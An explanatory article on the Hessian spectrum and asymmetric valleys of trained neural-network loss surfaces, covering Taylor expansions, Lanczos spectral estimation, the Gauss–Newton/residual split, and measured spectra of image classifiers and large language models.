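# Asymmetric valleys and the skewed Hessian spectrum of trained neural networks, and what they mean for optimisers

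## What are a loss surface, a Hessian and a minimum?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The loss surface is the training loss as a function of all the weights. Each setting of the weights is a location, and the loss there is the height. Where training stops, the surface hardly curves in most directions, curves up steeply in a few, and curves down slightly in some others. Along certain lines through such a point, the loss also rises quickly on one side and slowly on the other. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) introduced the name "asymmetric valley" for this shape.

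Both features affect how an optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights, should choose its steps. The lopsided shape is also a proposed reason why averaging the weights from several points in training often produces a network that does better on new data.

### Loss, gradient and SGD

A network with two weights is enough to show most of the ideas. Let it multiply its input by a and then by b, and train it on one example with input 1 and correct output 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss surface is

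L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Here it equals (ab − 1) times (b, a). Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. At a = 1, b = 0.5 the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is (−0.25, −0.5). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (1.025, 0.55), where the loss is about 0.095.

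Real training sets are too large for an optimiser to compute the gradient over every example at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so each step contains some noise.

The training loss is the average loss over the training set. The population loss is the average over all the data that the same source could produce, and a network generalises well if this loss is low too. Researchers estimate it from test examples kept out of training. As Zhao (2026) describes it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the question in classical theory is how large a sample must be before minimising the training loss comes close to minimising the population loss. If every SGD batch holds fresh examples, the estimated gradient is correct on average for the population loss, so SGD minimises that loss directly (*Lectures on optimization*, 2026).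 Once training reuses examples, the steps follow the training loss, whose low points may lie elsewhere. The image classifiers in the work on asymmetric valleys were trained on reused examples. In one experiment, He and colleagues went through the training images 200 times.

### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

Near any point, the gradient describes the surface as a tilted plane. The second-order Taylor expansion adds curvature. For a small change d in the weights w,

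L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ d·(Hd)

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes.

At a = b = 1 the small network's output is correct, so the loss and the gradient are both zero. The Hessian there is a two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 1. Raising a alone by a small amount s adds about ½s² to the loss, so the curvature in that direction is 1. Raising both weights equally, so that the point moves a distance s along the diagonal, adds about s², so the curvature is 2. If a rises and b falls by the same small amount, the two changes nearly cancel in the product ab, and the curvature is 0.

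The two diagonal directions are the eigenvectors of this Hessian, and the curvatures 2 and 0 are its eigenvalues. The Hessian of a smooth loss is always symmetric, so it has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as there are weights. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its own eigenvector, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. The direction that raises a alone lies halfway between the two diagonals, so its curvature is 1, the average of 2 and 0.

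The spectrum is the full set of eigenvalues. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) examined a network with about 47,000 weights, so its Hessian had more than two billion entries and about 47,000 eigenvalues. About 94% of the eigenvalues were within 0.0001 of zero, the largest was almost 40, and the most negative was −0.46.

### Minima, saddle points and basins

Strictly, a minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. On a smooth surface the gradient is zero at a minimum, but it can be zero at other points too. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Toronto, classifies points with zero gradient by the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If all are positive, the surface curves up in every direction and the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and the loss falls in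 some directions. If none is negative but some are zero, the Hessian is not enough to determine whether the point is a minimum, and higher derivatives are needed. For example, the function −w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but decreases on both sides.

The small network has a saddle point at a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. The Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −1 along the diagonal on which both weights rise and +1 along the other diagonal. At a = b = 1, one eigenvalue is zero, so the eigenvalues don't determine whether the point is a minimum. It is a minimum because the loss there is zero, and half a squared error cannot be negative.

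A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it and flat if the loss rises slowly. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, follow a common convention and use "sharpness" for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Chaudhari and colleagues use the broader notion of a wide valley, meaning a large region of low loss. A minimum can be sharp by the eigenvalue measure and still lie in a wide valley. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, plotted the loss of an image classifier around a point on its training path and found a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one.

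Sharpness also depends on how the product ab is split between the two weights. Every pair with ab = 1 makes the small network compute the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). He and colleagues cite a general result by Laurent Dinh and co-workers, who made minima arbitrarily sharp by rewriting the weights without changing generalisation. So comparing sharpness alone proves little about which of two networks will do better on new data.

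A basin is a region of low loss. Two solutions lie in the same basin if the loss does not rise along the straight line between them. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the line between them crosses the saddle point at height 0.5, so they lie in different basins. Between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) the loss also rises, but never above 0.008, so in practice the test needs a tolerance. To apply the test, He and colleagues plot the loss along the line and look for a "bump".

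Basins matter for weight averaging, which returns the mean of several points on one training path instead of the last point. Its best-known form, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), takes an equally weighted mean of points from late in an SGD run. He et al. argue that this mean lands on the gentler side of an asymmetric valley.

### Why an end point is a minimum only by habit

Researchers usually call the point where training stops a minimum. The eigenvalue of −0.46 shows that this usage is loose, because a smooth function cannot curve downward in any direction at a minimum. Chaudhari and colleagues describe such directions as descent directions that the optimiser missed. Haowei He and colleagues concede that end points like theirs are technically saddle points, but treat them as minima.

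Training can end at a point that is neither a minimum nor a saddle point, since both require a zero gradient. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet photograph collection. Within each stretch of constant learning rate, the training loss levelled off while the gradient of the full training loss stayed roughly the same size. Smaller learning rates left larger gradients, and extending one run from 90 to 300 epochs (passes through the data) did not make the gradient vanish. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way, but on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection, the gradient could reach zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain the persistent gradients by proposing that the weights keep moving around a region while the loss, averaged over time, settles.

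*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports a similar split. With well-performing optimisers, the full gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet, although the optimisers were still making progress.

In recent language-model runs, gradients have even grown during training. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that they tended to do so for most optimisers under two common schedules for lowering the learning rate. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) reports a model with 120 million weights whose gradient more than doubled towards the end. Defazio's explanation involves normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation. Batch normalisation standardises the activations, the numbers that pass between layers,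 over a batch and then applies a learned scale and offset. Haowei He and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation is a major cause of asymmetric valleys.

Shrinking the weights just before a normalisation layer leaves the network's output unchanged but enlarges the gradient. Weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, does shrink them, and Defazio derives the ratio at which the two effects balance:

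gradient size / weight size = √(2λ/γ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and γ is the learning rate. As γ falls towards zero at the end of a run, the ratio climbs. The same formula may account for part of what Zhang and colleagues saw, since ResNet101 has normalisation layers too and its gradients were larger at smaller learning rates. The size of a gradient is therefore a poor gauge of how far training stopped from a minimum. Gradients from single batches, which Defazio discusses, are weaker evidence again, because batch noise would keep them above zero even at an exact minimum. The ImageNet result survives both objections: it concerns the full training loss, and rescaling the weights can enlarge a gradient but cannot produce one where there is none.

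In this field, "minimum" means a point where the loss has more or less stopped falling, though the surface still has a little downward curvature and often some slope.

### Why curvature at a point cannot reveal asymmetry

Take the line through a = b = 1 on which both weights rise or fall together, and write t for the amount added to each. Along this line the loss is a function of one variable:

f(t) = ½((1 + t)² − 1)² = 2t² + 2t³ + ½t⁴

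The second-order approximation keeps only 2t², which gives 0.5 at both t = 0.5 and t = −0.5. The true values are 0.78 and 0.28, so the loss rises nearly three times as high on the positive side as on the negative side. The Hessian at the centre does not capture this difference.

Flipping any curve left to right about a point swaps its steep and gentle sides but leaves its second derivative at that point unchanged. So we can't determine from that second derivative alone whether a curve is lopsided, or which side is steeper.

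Carrying the Taylor expansion to third order shows where asymmetry does come in. For a move of distance s along a direction u of length 1,

L(w + su) = L(w) + s·m + ½s²·h + ⅙s³·k + …

where m, h and k are the slope, the curvature and the third derivative along the line. Subtracting the loss at the same distance on the other side leaves

L(w + su) − L(w − su) = 2s·m + ⅓s³·k + …

The curvature h has dropped out.

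The slope term matters because the gradient is often not zero where training ends. One unit to the right of x = 0.2, the symmetrical parabola x² has a height of 1.44, while one unit to the left its height is 0.64. A lopsided measurement can therefore come from a lopsided valley or from an off-centre starting point in a symmetrical one, and only a plot that reaches up both walls can distinguish the two.

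The third derivative is the rate at which curvature changes along the line. In the small network, the curvature along the diagonal is 2 at the centre, 5.75 at t = 0.5 and −0.25 at t = −0.5, so the Hessian can be quite different depending on where in the valley the optimiser stops. In real training, the weights move far enough for the third-order term to matter. Damian and colleagues needed this term to explain why gradient descent often doesn't diverge even when its steps are too long for the local curvature. As the weights swing back and forth across a sharp direction, the third-order term pushes them towards places of lower curvature.

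A loss surface can depart from a parabola and still be symmetric. Ma and colleagues plotted the loss along the gradient direction for three image classifiers near the end of training. They found that it grew more slowly than a parabola and that the quadratic approximation was good only very close to the minimum. They model this with a symmetric curve. A fourth-order term can flatten both sides of the minimum equally, and only odd-order terms make the sides differ.

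Kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, are the other source of asymmetry. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its kink at zero creates kinks in the loss surface. For example, a function that equals 3x to the right of zero and −x to the left has a minimum at zero but no second derivative there. At x = 0.01 the second derivative is zero, even though the slope changes from 3 to −1 a short distance to the left, at x = 0.

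It is less clear how often this matters for real networks. *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that a ReLU network is smooth at almost every setting of its weights, so a randomly chosen point will not lie on a crease. But training does not choose points at random. For ReLU networks with the hinge loss, which is itself made of straight pieces, *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) proves that every local minimum lies on a crease unless the surface around it is perfectly flat. The proof does not carry over directly to the curved losses that most classifiers use. Grosse tells students that they can usually ignore the kinks and compute derivatives anyway, although the resulting Taylor approximation is inaccurate. That advice is sound for taking a training step, but an inaccurate approximation does not help in deciding whether a valley is lopsided. Haowei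 He and colleagues therefore evaluate the loss at a series of points along a line, and their definition of asymmetry excludes a small neighbourhood of the end point.

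## What does the Hessian spectrum of a trained network look like?

Nearly all of a trained network's Hessian eigenvalues lie close to zero, in a group called the bulk. A few large positive eigenvalues, called outliers, are separate from the bulk, and some eigenvalues are negative. In small image classifiers, the positive tail (the eigenvalues above the bulk) extends much further than the negative tail below it. Two recent measurements on very large language models found large negative eigenvalues, and in one of them the negative tail was nearly four times as long as the positive one. Whether these results change the general description depends on the resolution of the measurements and on the text used to compute the loss.

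### How to estimate a spectrum without storing the matrix

The Hessian of a network with 70 billion weights has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. But we can compute the product of the Hessian H and a vector v without storing H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. Barak Pearlmutter's method computes it by taking the dot product of the gradient and v, then differentiating the result with respect to the weights. According to Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, this takes about as much computation as two gradients.

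In the small network with weights a and b, take v = (1, 0). Then g·v is (ab − 1)b, and its derivatives with respect to a and b are b² and 2ab − 1. At a = b = 1, both derivatives are 1, so Hv = (1, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian.

A cruder method computes the gradient at two nearby points, w + εv and w − εv, and divides the difference by 2ε. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use it for models so large that their weights must be spread over many processors. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, the gradients are almost identical and rounding errors dominate their difference.

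The Lanczos recurrence turns these products into estimates of eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1 and builds further vectors, each perpendicular to the earlier ones:

βₖ₊₁qₖ₊₁ = Hqₖ − αₖqₖ − βₖqₖ₋₁

Here αₖ is qₖ·(Hqₖ), the curvature along qₖ, and βₖ₊₁ is the number that gives qₖ₊₁ length 1. After m steps, the α values form the diagonal of an m-by-m matrix, and the β values fill the entries directly above and below it. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called Ritz values, estimate eigenvalues of H. Each Ritz value's weight is the square of the first entry in its normalised eigenvector.

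With (1, 0) as the starting vector in the small network, α₁ is 1 and the remainder is (0, 1), which becomes q₂. The little matrix again has 1 in every entry, so the Ritz values are 2 and 0, each with a weight of one half. These values and weights match the spectrum exactly, because half of the eigenvalues are 2 and half are 0.

For a real network, m is much smaller than the number of parameters, so a Ritz value usually represents a group of eigenvalues. Its weight is roughly the share of the starting vector that lies along that group's eigenvectors. A random vector lies equally along all eigenvectors on average, so the weight also estimates the fraction of eigenvalues in the group. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages these estimates over several random starting vectors.

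Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue exactly. With 90 steps and ten random starts, the area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. The method is still slow. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, one random start on the ImageNet photographs took about half as long as training the network.

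### What the method resolves badly

Lanczos finds the ends of the spectrum first and small eigenvalues last. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. That limit is about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest eigenvalue with 1,200 steps, but only a hundred times smaller with ten. If there are also large negative eigenvalues, the method must resolve both ends before it reaches the middle, which Meterez and colleagues estimate effectively halves the number of steps.

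The inside of the bulk is therefore the least certain part of most published spectra. Ghorbani and colleagues also replace each eigenvalue with a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so their plots cannot show whether an eigenvalue of size 0.001 is positive or negative. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) has the same limitation for a 70-billion-weight language model, where one Ritz value represents practically all directions. That value was 0.0145 on one collection of text and about 0.000001 on another. Granziol leaves open whether these directions are exactly flat or nearly flat.

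Rounding errors also gradually make the Lanczos vectors less perpendicular than they should be, and the recurrence then finds the same eigenvalue again. These duplicates are called ghosts. Keeping every earlier vector and removing any overlap at each step prevents them, but Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes of memory to do this for one snapshot of a model with about 150 million weights. Granziol skipped this correction for the largest models. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, several ghosts appeared within 25 steps, so Granziol recommends fewer than 20 steps and often uses ten.

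Ghosts can inflate the number of outliers, but they do not lengthen a tail because they are copies of real eigenvalues. In exact arithmetic, Ritz values never fall outside the range of the true eigenvalues. A short run can therefore understate how far a tail reaches, but it cannot overstate it unless the Hessian-vector products are wrong.

### Count and reach

Here, "skewed" describes how far the positive and negative tails of the spectrum extend from zero, not how many eigenvalues have each sign. Suppose a Hessian has 600 eigenvalues at −0.01, 399 at 0.01 and one at 40. Most of its eigenvalues are negative, but the spectrum is strongly skewed towards the positive side because the positive tail extends 4,000 times as far as the negative one.

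How far the spectrum extends is easier to measure than how many eigenvalues are negative, because the Lanczos algorithm finds the extreme eigenvalues first, while a count by sign depends on a great many eigenvalues too small to resolve. Podorozhny therefore ignores a band around zero and counts an eigenvalue as negative only if it lies below −0.001 times the largest eigenvalue. The "negative spectral mass" is the share of eigenvalues below this cut-off. Because the cut-off is relative to the largest eigenvalue, rescaling the loss does not change the result.

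However, this count leaves out many real descent directions. Chaudhari and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of almost 40 in their 47,000-weight network, so the cut-off there would be about −0.04. An eigenvalue of −0.03 would not count, even though the surface curves downward in that direction.

### Image classifiers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, studied networks small enough for the Hessian spectrum to be computed exactly. They trained the networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and compared the eigenvalues before and after. After training, most eigenvalues were concentrated around zero, and a few were large, positive and well separated from the rest. Widening the networks mainly added eigenvalues near zero.

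They then trained networks to separate two clouds of points in a plane. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the bulk, and these grew when the clouds overlapped more. The outliers therefore depended on the data, unlike the size of the bulk, which depended on the size of the network. Some small negative eigenvalues remained after training.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, tested how the Hessian spectrum depends on the data by varying the number of classes. They generated 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points and trained a small network to tell them apart. In their main ReLU experiment, the number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of classes.

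The match is less close in the wider set of runs. For ReLU networks trained with full gradient descent, a cut-off chosen by eye gave 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers, while placing it at the widest gap gave 3, 6, 11, 4 and 50. Networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, fitted the rule less well. With 5, 10 and 20 classes, their widest gap came after only two or three eigenvalues. Many classifiers have about one outlier per class, but the number depends on where the researcher places the cut-off.

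Sagun and co-workers also trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 digits, continuing well after the loss had more or less stopped falling. The largest eigenvalues hardly changed with network size. The share of negative eigenvalues also stayed the same, so larger networks had more directions of downward curvature. However, the negative tail did not get longer, and the negative eigenvalues remained orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

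Chaudhari and colleagues also studied a network trained on MNIST and found a strongly skewed spectrum. Its positive tail extended nearly 90 times as far from zero as its negative tail, which ended at −0.46. Two independent training runs gave similar spectra, and Chaudhari and colleagues report the same general shape for other architectures and datasets.

These were all small models. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, measured VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several standard image collections with ten classes each. To get sharper outliers, Papyan computed the top ten eigenvalues and eigenvectors precisely, removed them from the matrix, and used Lanczos on the rest. The spectrum again had a bulk around zero and about ten outliers. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of passes through the data, even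 though Papyan had chosen the starting learning rate from 100 candidates and lowered it twice.

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum during training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated before training, but in a ResNet-32 trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, they disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. For the rest of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. Without batch normalisation, the outliers were much further from the bulk.

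On ImageNet the skew was much weaker. At the end of training a ResNet-18, the sizes of the negative eigenvalues added up to almost as much as those of the positive ones, 0.434 against 0.449 on the scale that Ghorbani and colleagues use. Squaring the eigenvalues before adding them gives the large ones more weight. The totals were then 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones, compared with 0.025 and 0.179 on CIFAR-10.

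Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that earlier work found a strong skew because it used tiny datasets. A network can fit MNIST or CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but even a much larger model than theirs would not reach zero loss on ImageNet. Their totals of 0.434 and 0.449 show that negative curvature was a substantial part of the spectrum on ImageNet. The two tails may still have differed in length, because many moderate negative eigenvalues can add up to as much as a few very large positive ones.

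### Language models

Granziol applied ten-step Lanczos to a 70-billion-weight Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by further training on its outputs. The Ritz values ran from about −82,222 to 21,408 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and from about −72,160 to 23,686 on a sample of news articles. In both cases the negative tail was more than three times as long as the positive one, the opposite of the skew in small classifiers.

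The WikiText figures correspond to only about 22 large negative eigenvalues and 28 large positive ones, since each weight in the estimate is a fraction of 70 billion eigenvalues. These counts are rough because they come from a single random starting vector and may include ghosts. The rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues also implies that ten steps could not separate eigenvalues smaller than about 800 in magnitude from the bulk. The measurement therefore gives some information about how far the spectrum extends, but almost none about how many of the remaining eigenvalues are positive or negative.

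Granziol and Juarev also examined OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, and again found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They used WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia text, in sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). They took ten Lanczos steps without correcting for the Lanczos vectors' loss of perpendicularity. They describe the result as "only indicative" because they do not know what text OpenAI used for training.

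The numerical method adds some doubt for this model. Granziol and Juarev used the two-gradient method with ε = 0.0001. In their tests on Pythia-160M, a model about 750 times smaller, clear outliers appeared only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, and random symmetric matrices typically have eigenvalues of both signs. The run on the OpenAI model was therefore at the lower edge of the range that worked for Pythia, though Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious distortion from rounding. This doubt doesn't apply to the 70-billion-weight result, for which Granziol used Pearlmutter's method.

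The choice of text is a more serious problem for both results. Even where the loss on the training data has stopped falling, the loss on other data can still be steep and curve downward. Granziol and Juarev read the large negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the text.

Granziol's experiment with Pythia-12B supports this explanation. The model was trained on the Pile, which is public, so Granziol could compute the loss on the model's own training text. With a small sample of the Pile, the spectrum had negative eigenvalues, but with a larger sample they disappeared. On Wikipedia articles, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues, but the large negative ones remained.

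Granziol treats the Wikipedia set as text from outside the training data, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the difference may come from the mix of text rather than from whether the model had seen it. The Pythia run also used only 20 steps, too few to show negative eigenvalues much smaller than 1/400 of the largest, so they may have shrunk without vanishing. Even so, a spectrum with large positive eigenvalues and negative ones too small to see has the same skew found in small classifiers.

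The results for the two largest models do not contradict that skew, because it is a finding about the training loss and neither measurement used the model's known training data. Granziol and Juarev also lacked the resources to repeat their run with different amounts of text, the check that changed the result for Pythia-12B. The large models do show that a trained network can have very strong downward curvature in its loss on some other collection of text.

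Meterez and colleagues measured the spectrum of a smaller language model in much finer detail. They trained a model with about 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens of web text, then measured its Hessian with 1,200 Lanczos steps over 10 million tokens. Using 100 million tokens made no significant difference. With small or medium training batches, the spectrum often split at about 8,192 eigenvalues, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. This resembles the classifiers' one outlier per class, since a language model's possible next tokens are its classes.

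Below this group, the eigenvalues fell gradually, roughly in proportion to the rank raised to the power −0.65, so an eigenvalue 100 times further down the ranking was about 20 times smaller. Much of the apparent single spike at zero in a ten-step measurement may be a gradual decline of this kind.

Their model had negative eigenvalues too, and the most striking ones appeared in a Hessian rescaled for Adam, the optimiser they used. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the Hessian that matters for its steps has to be rescaled in the same way. In this rescaled Hessian, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 sequences, and significantly larger at 1,024.

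The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly inactive neurons there have gradients so close to zero that the curvature is greatly inflated when Adam divides by the gradients' usual size. If so, the long negative tail comes largely from Adam's rescaling and is not evidence that the ordinary Hessian has lost its skew.

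## Why are most eigenvalues near zero, and why is the positive tail the longer one?

The Hessian of a training loss is the sum of a Gauss–Newton term and a residual term. The Gauss–Newton term has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses. The residual term can have eigenvalues of either sign, but it is proportional to the prediction errors, so it shrinks as the network fits its data. This explains much of why the positive tail is longer. There is less agreement about why most eigenvalues are near zero. Researchers have attributed this to a shortage of training examples, to approximate symmetries of the network, and to symmetries of a slightly different network or dataset.

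### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss ℓ on one example depends on the weights only through the network's output f. By the chain rule, its slope along weight i is ℓ′(f) · ∂f/∂wᵢ. Differentiating again along weight j gives two terms:

∂²ℓ/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = ℓ″(f) · (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ) + ℓ′(f) · ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

Averaging the first term over the training set gives the Gauss–Newton term G, and averaging the second gives the residual term R, so H = G + R. If the network has several outputs, ℓ″ becomes a matrix and R becomes a sum with one term per output.

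The curvature of G along a direction v is the average of ℓ″(f) times the squared rate of change of f along v. If the loss is convex in the output, ℓ″ is never negative. The square is never negative either, so G has no negative eigenvalues. Half the squared error is one such loss, with ℓ″ = 1.

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss instead. The network gives each class a score, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the score of class c changes at rate u_c along v, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that change is

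Σ p_c u_c² − (Σ p_c u_c)²

where p_c is the probability of class c. This is the variance of u when we draw a class at random with these probabilities, and a variance is never negative either.

The factor ℓ′ in R is the prediction error. If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′ is f minus the correct output. If the loss is cross-entropy, ℓ′ is each class's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If every prediction is exactly right, R is zero and the Hessian equals G.

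In the small network with output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)², G has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. R has zeros on its diagonal and the error, ab − 1, in its other two entries. At a = b = 1 the error is zero, so R is zero and the Hessian equals G, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.

At a = b = 1.1 the output is 1.21, the error is 0.21, and the eigenvalues are 2.63 and −0.21. The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction that raises a and lowers b, which was flat at the minimum. Changing each weight by a small amount s in this direction gives an output of (1.1 + s)(1.1 − s) = 1.21 − s², which is closer to the target. At a = b = 0.9 the output is already too low, so the same change increases the error, and the eigenvalue is +0.19. A direction that is flat at the minimum can therefore have positive or negative curvature away from it. In this network the Hessian has a negative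 eigenvalue whenever ab is above 1 or below ⅓.

The diagonal entries of R are zero away from the kinks in any ReLU network without normalisation layers, not just in this example, because the output is piecewise linear in each individual weight. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of R add up to zero. G has no negative eigenvalues, so the positive eigenvalues of H = G + R must add up to at least as much as the negative ones in absolute value. This constrains only the totals, so H can still have a long negative tail if the errors are large.

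Under cross-entropy, G shrinks along with R, so the shrinking of R does not fully explain the skew. With two classes and probability p for the correct one, the factor in G is p(1 − p) and the error in R has size 1 − p. At p = 0.99, these are 0.0099 and 0.01. G still tends to outweigh R because its contributions from different examples are all non-negative, so they add up, while the second derivatives in R have both signs and can cancel.

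Kinks complicate the split for ReLU networks. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking* (Arjevani, 2026) gives the example of a unit with one weight, w, that outputs x − w when that is positive and zero otherwise. For any single x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero except at the kink, so software that differentiates example by example computes zero curvature. But if x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is a smooth function of w with a second derivative of about 0.4 at w = 0. A Hessian computed example by example can therefore miss part of the curvature of the population loss, and the missing part belongs to R.

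### Negative eigenvalues and the remaining loss

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, predicted how quickly negative eigenvalues should fade. They picture a valley with a level floor made of minima. Let θᵢ be the distance up the i-th wall, φ the position along the floor and λᵢ(φ) the steepness of that wall:

L = L* + ½ Σ λᵢ(φ) θᵢ²

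On the floor every θᵢ is zero, so the curvature along the floor is zero too. Above the floor, the second derivative along φ is ½ Σ λᵢ″(φ) θᵢ², which can be negative. When it is negative, a network slightly above the floor has small negative eigenvalues, as it would at a saddle point, even though there are true minima directly below. On this view, such eigenvalues are not necessarily the missed descent directions that Chaudhari and colleagues took them for.

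The noise in SGD keeps the weights hovering. With learning rate η, batch size S and M training examples, Wei and Schwab derive an average θᵢ² of about

(η/2S)(1 − S/M)

The excess loss and the curvature along the floor are both proportional to this quantity, so changing the learning rate or batch size should change them together. The calculation leaves out the mixed derivatives between walls and floor, but these lower the small eigenvalues by an amount that is also proportional to θᵢ², so the prediction still holds.

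Wei and Schwab tested this on a network with one hidden layer and 6,220 weights, trained on 500 MNIST images. They used a cross-entropy loss with slightly softened labels, because ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow and has no true minimum. After 10,000 epochs of full-batch gradient descent, they continued training from the same point with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and batches of 5 to 250 images, so that the runs settled at different losses. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly linear in the training loss, and the fitted line passed very close to the origin.

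The split alone does not imply a straight line. In the small network, the negative eigenvalue at a = b = 1.1 equals minus the error, and the error is the square root of twice the loss. Cutting the loss to a quarter would therefore only halve the eigenvalue. The results differ because the small network's minima lie on the curve ab = 1, whereas Wei and Schwab assume that the floor is straight over short distances. Their result suggests that the bending of the floor mattered little near the minimum they studied.

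It is a single tiny network, and every run started from the same minimum. But the direction of the effect agrees with larger measurements by Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that negative curvature made up a larger share of the spectrum on ImageNet, where the loss stayed higher, than on CIFAR-10. The same reasoning applies to language models measured on text they predict poorly, because their errors, and therefore the residual term, stay large.

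### Why a few eigenvalues are so large

G is the average of each example's output gradient's outer product with itself, weighted by ℓ″, so its spectrum depends on how similar those gradients are. With 1,000 examples, gradients of length 1 and ℓ″ equal to 1, G has 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues of 0.001 if the gradients are all perpendicular. If they are identical, it has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1. If they fall into ten equal groups, identical within a group and perpendicular between groups, it has ten nonzero eigenvalues of 0.1.

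Papyan traces the outliers of classifiers to groups of this kind. For each training image, Papyan considers the loss gradient that it would have under every possible label, and then averages these gradients by true class and by assumed label. With C classes, the averages account for three sets of large eigenvalues:

- The overall mean gradient produces the single largest outlier.
- Differences between the class means produce the next C − 1.
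- Differences between assumed labels within a class produce another C(C − 1), which are smaller and often merge into a "mini-bulk".

The main bulk comes from the remaining variation among images with the same class and assumed label. Papyan tests each attribution by removing the component from the matrix and checking that the matching feature disappears from the spectrum. For ten classes, the first two sets produce ten outliers, which fits the rule of about one per class. The third set adds 90 eigenvalues that could easily be mistaken for part of the bulk in a coarse measurement.

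This is good evidence about which gradients the outliers come from, but it explains less well why the outliers exist, because it takes the grouping of the gradients as given. Arjevani objects that such decompositions are made after the fact, and points to a regression problem that has a single output and no classes, yet has more outliers as the number of inputs grows.

Gradients can also align for reasons unrelated to classes. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, studied a network with three outputs and random inputs. The network had three more large eigenvalues with ReLUs than without them. ReLUs never output negative numbers, so the gradients from different inputs have a common mean, and that mean produces one large eigenvalue per output.

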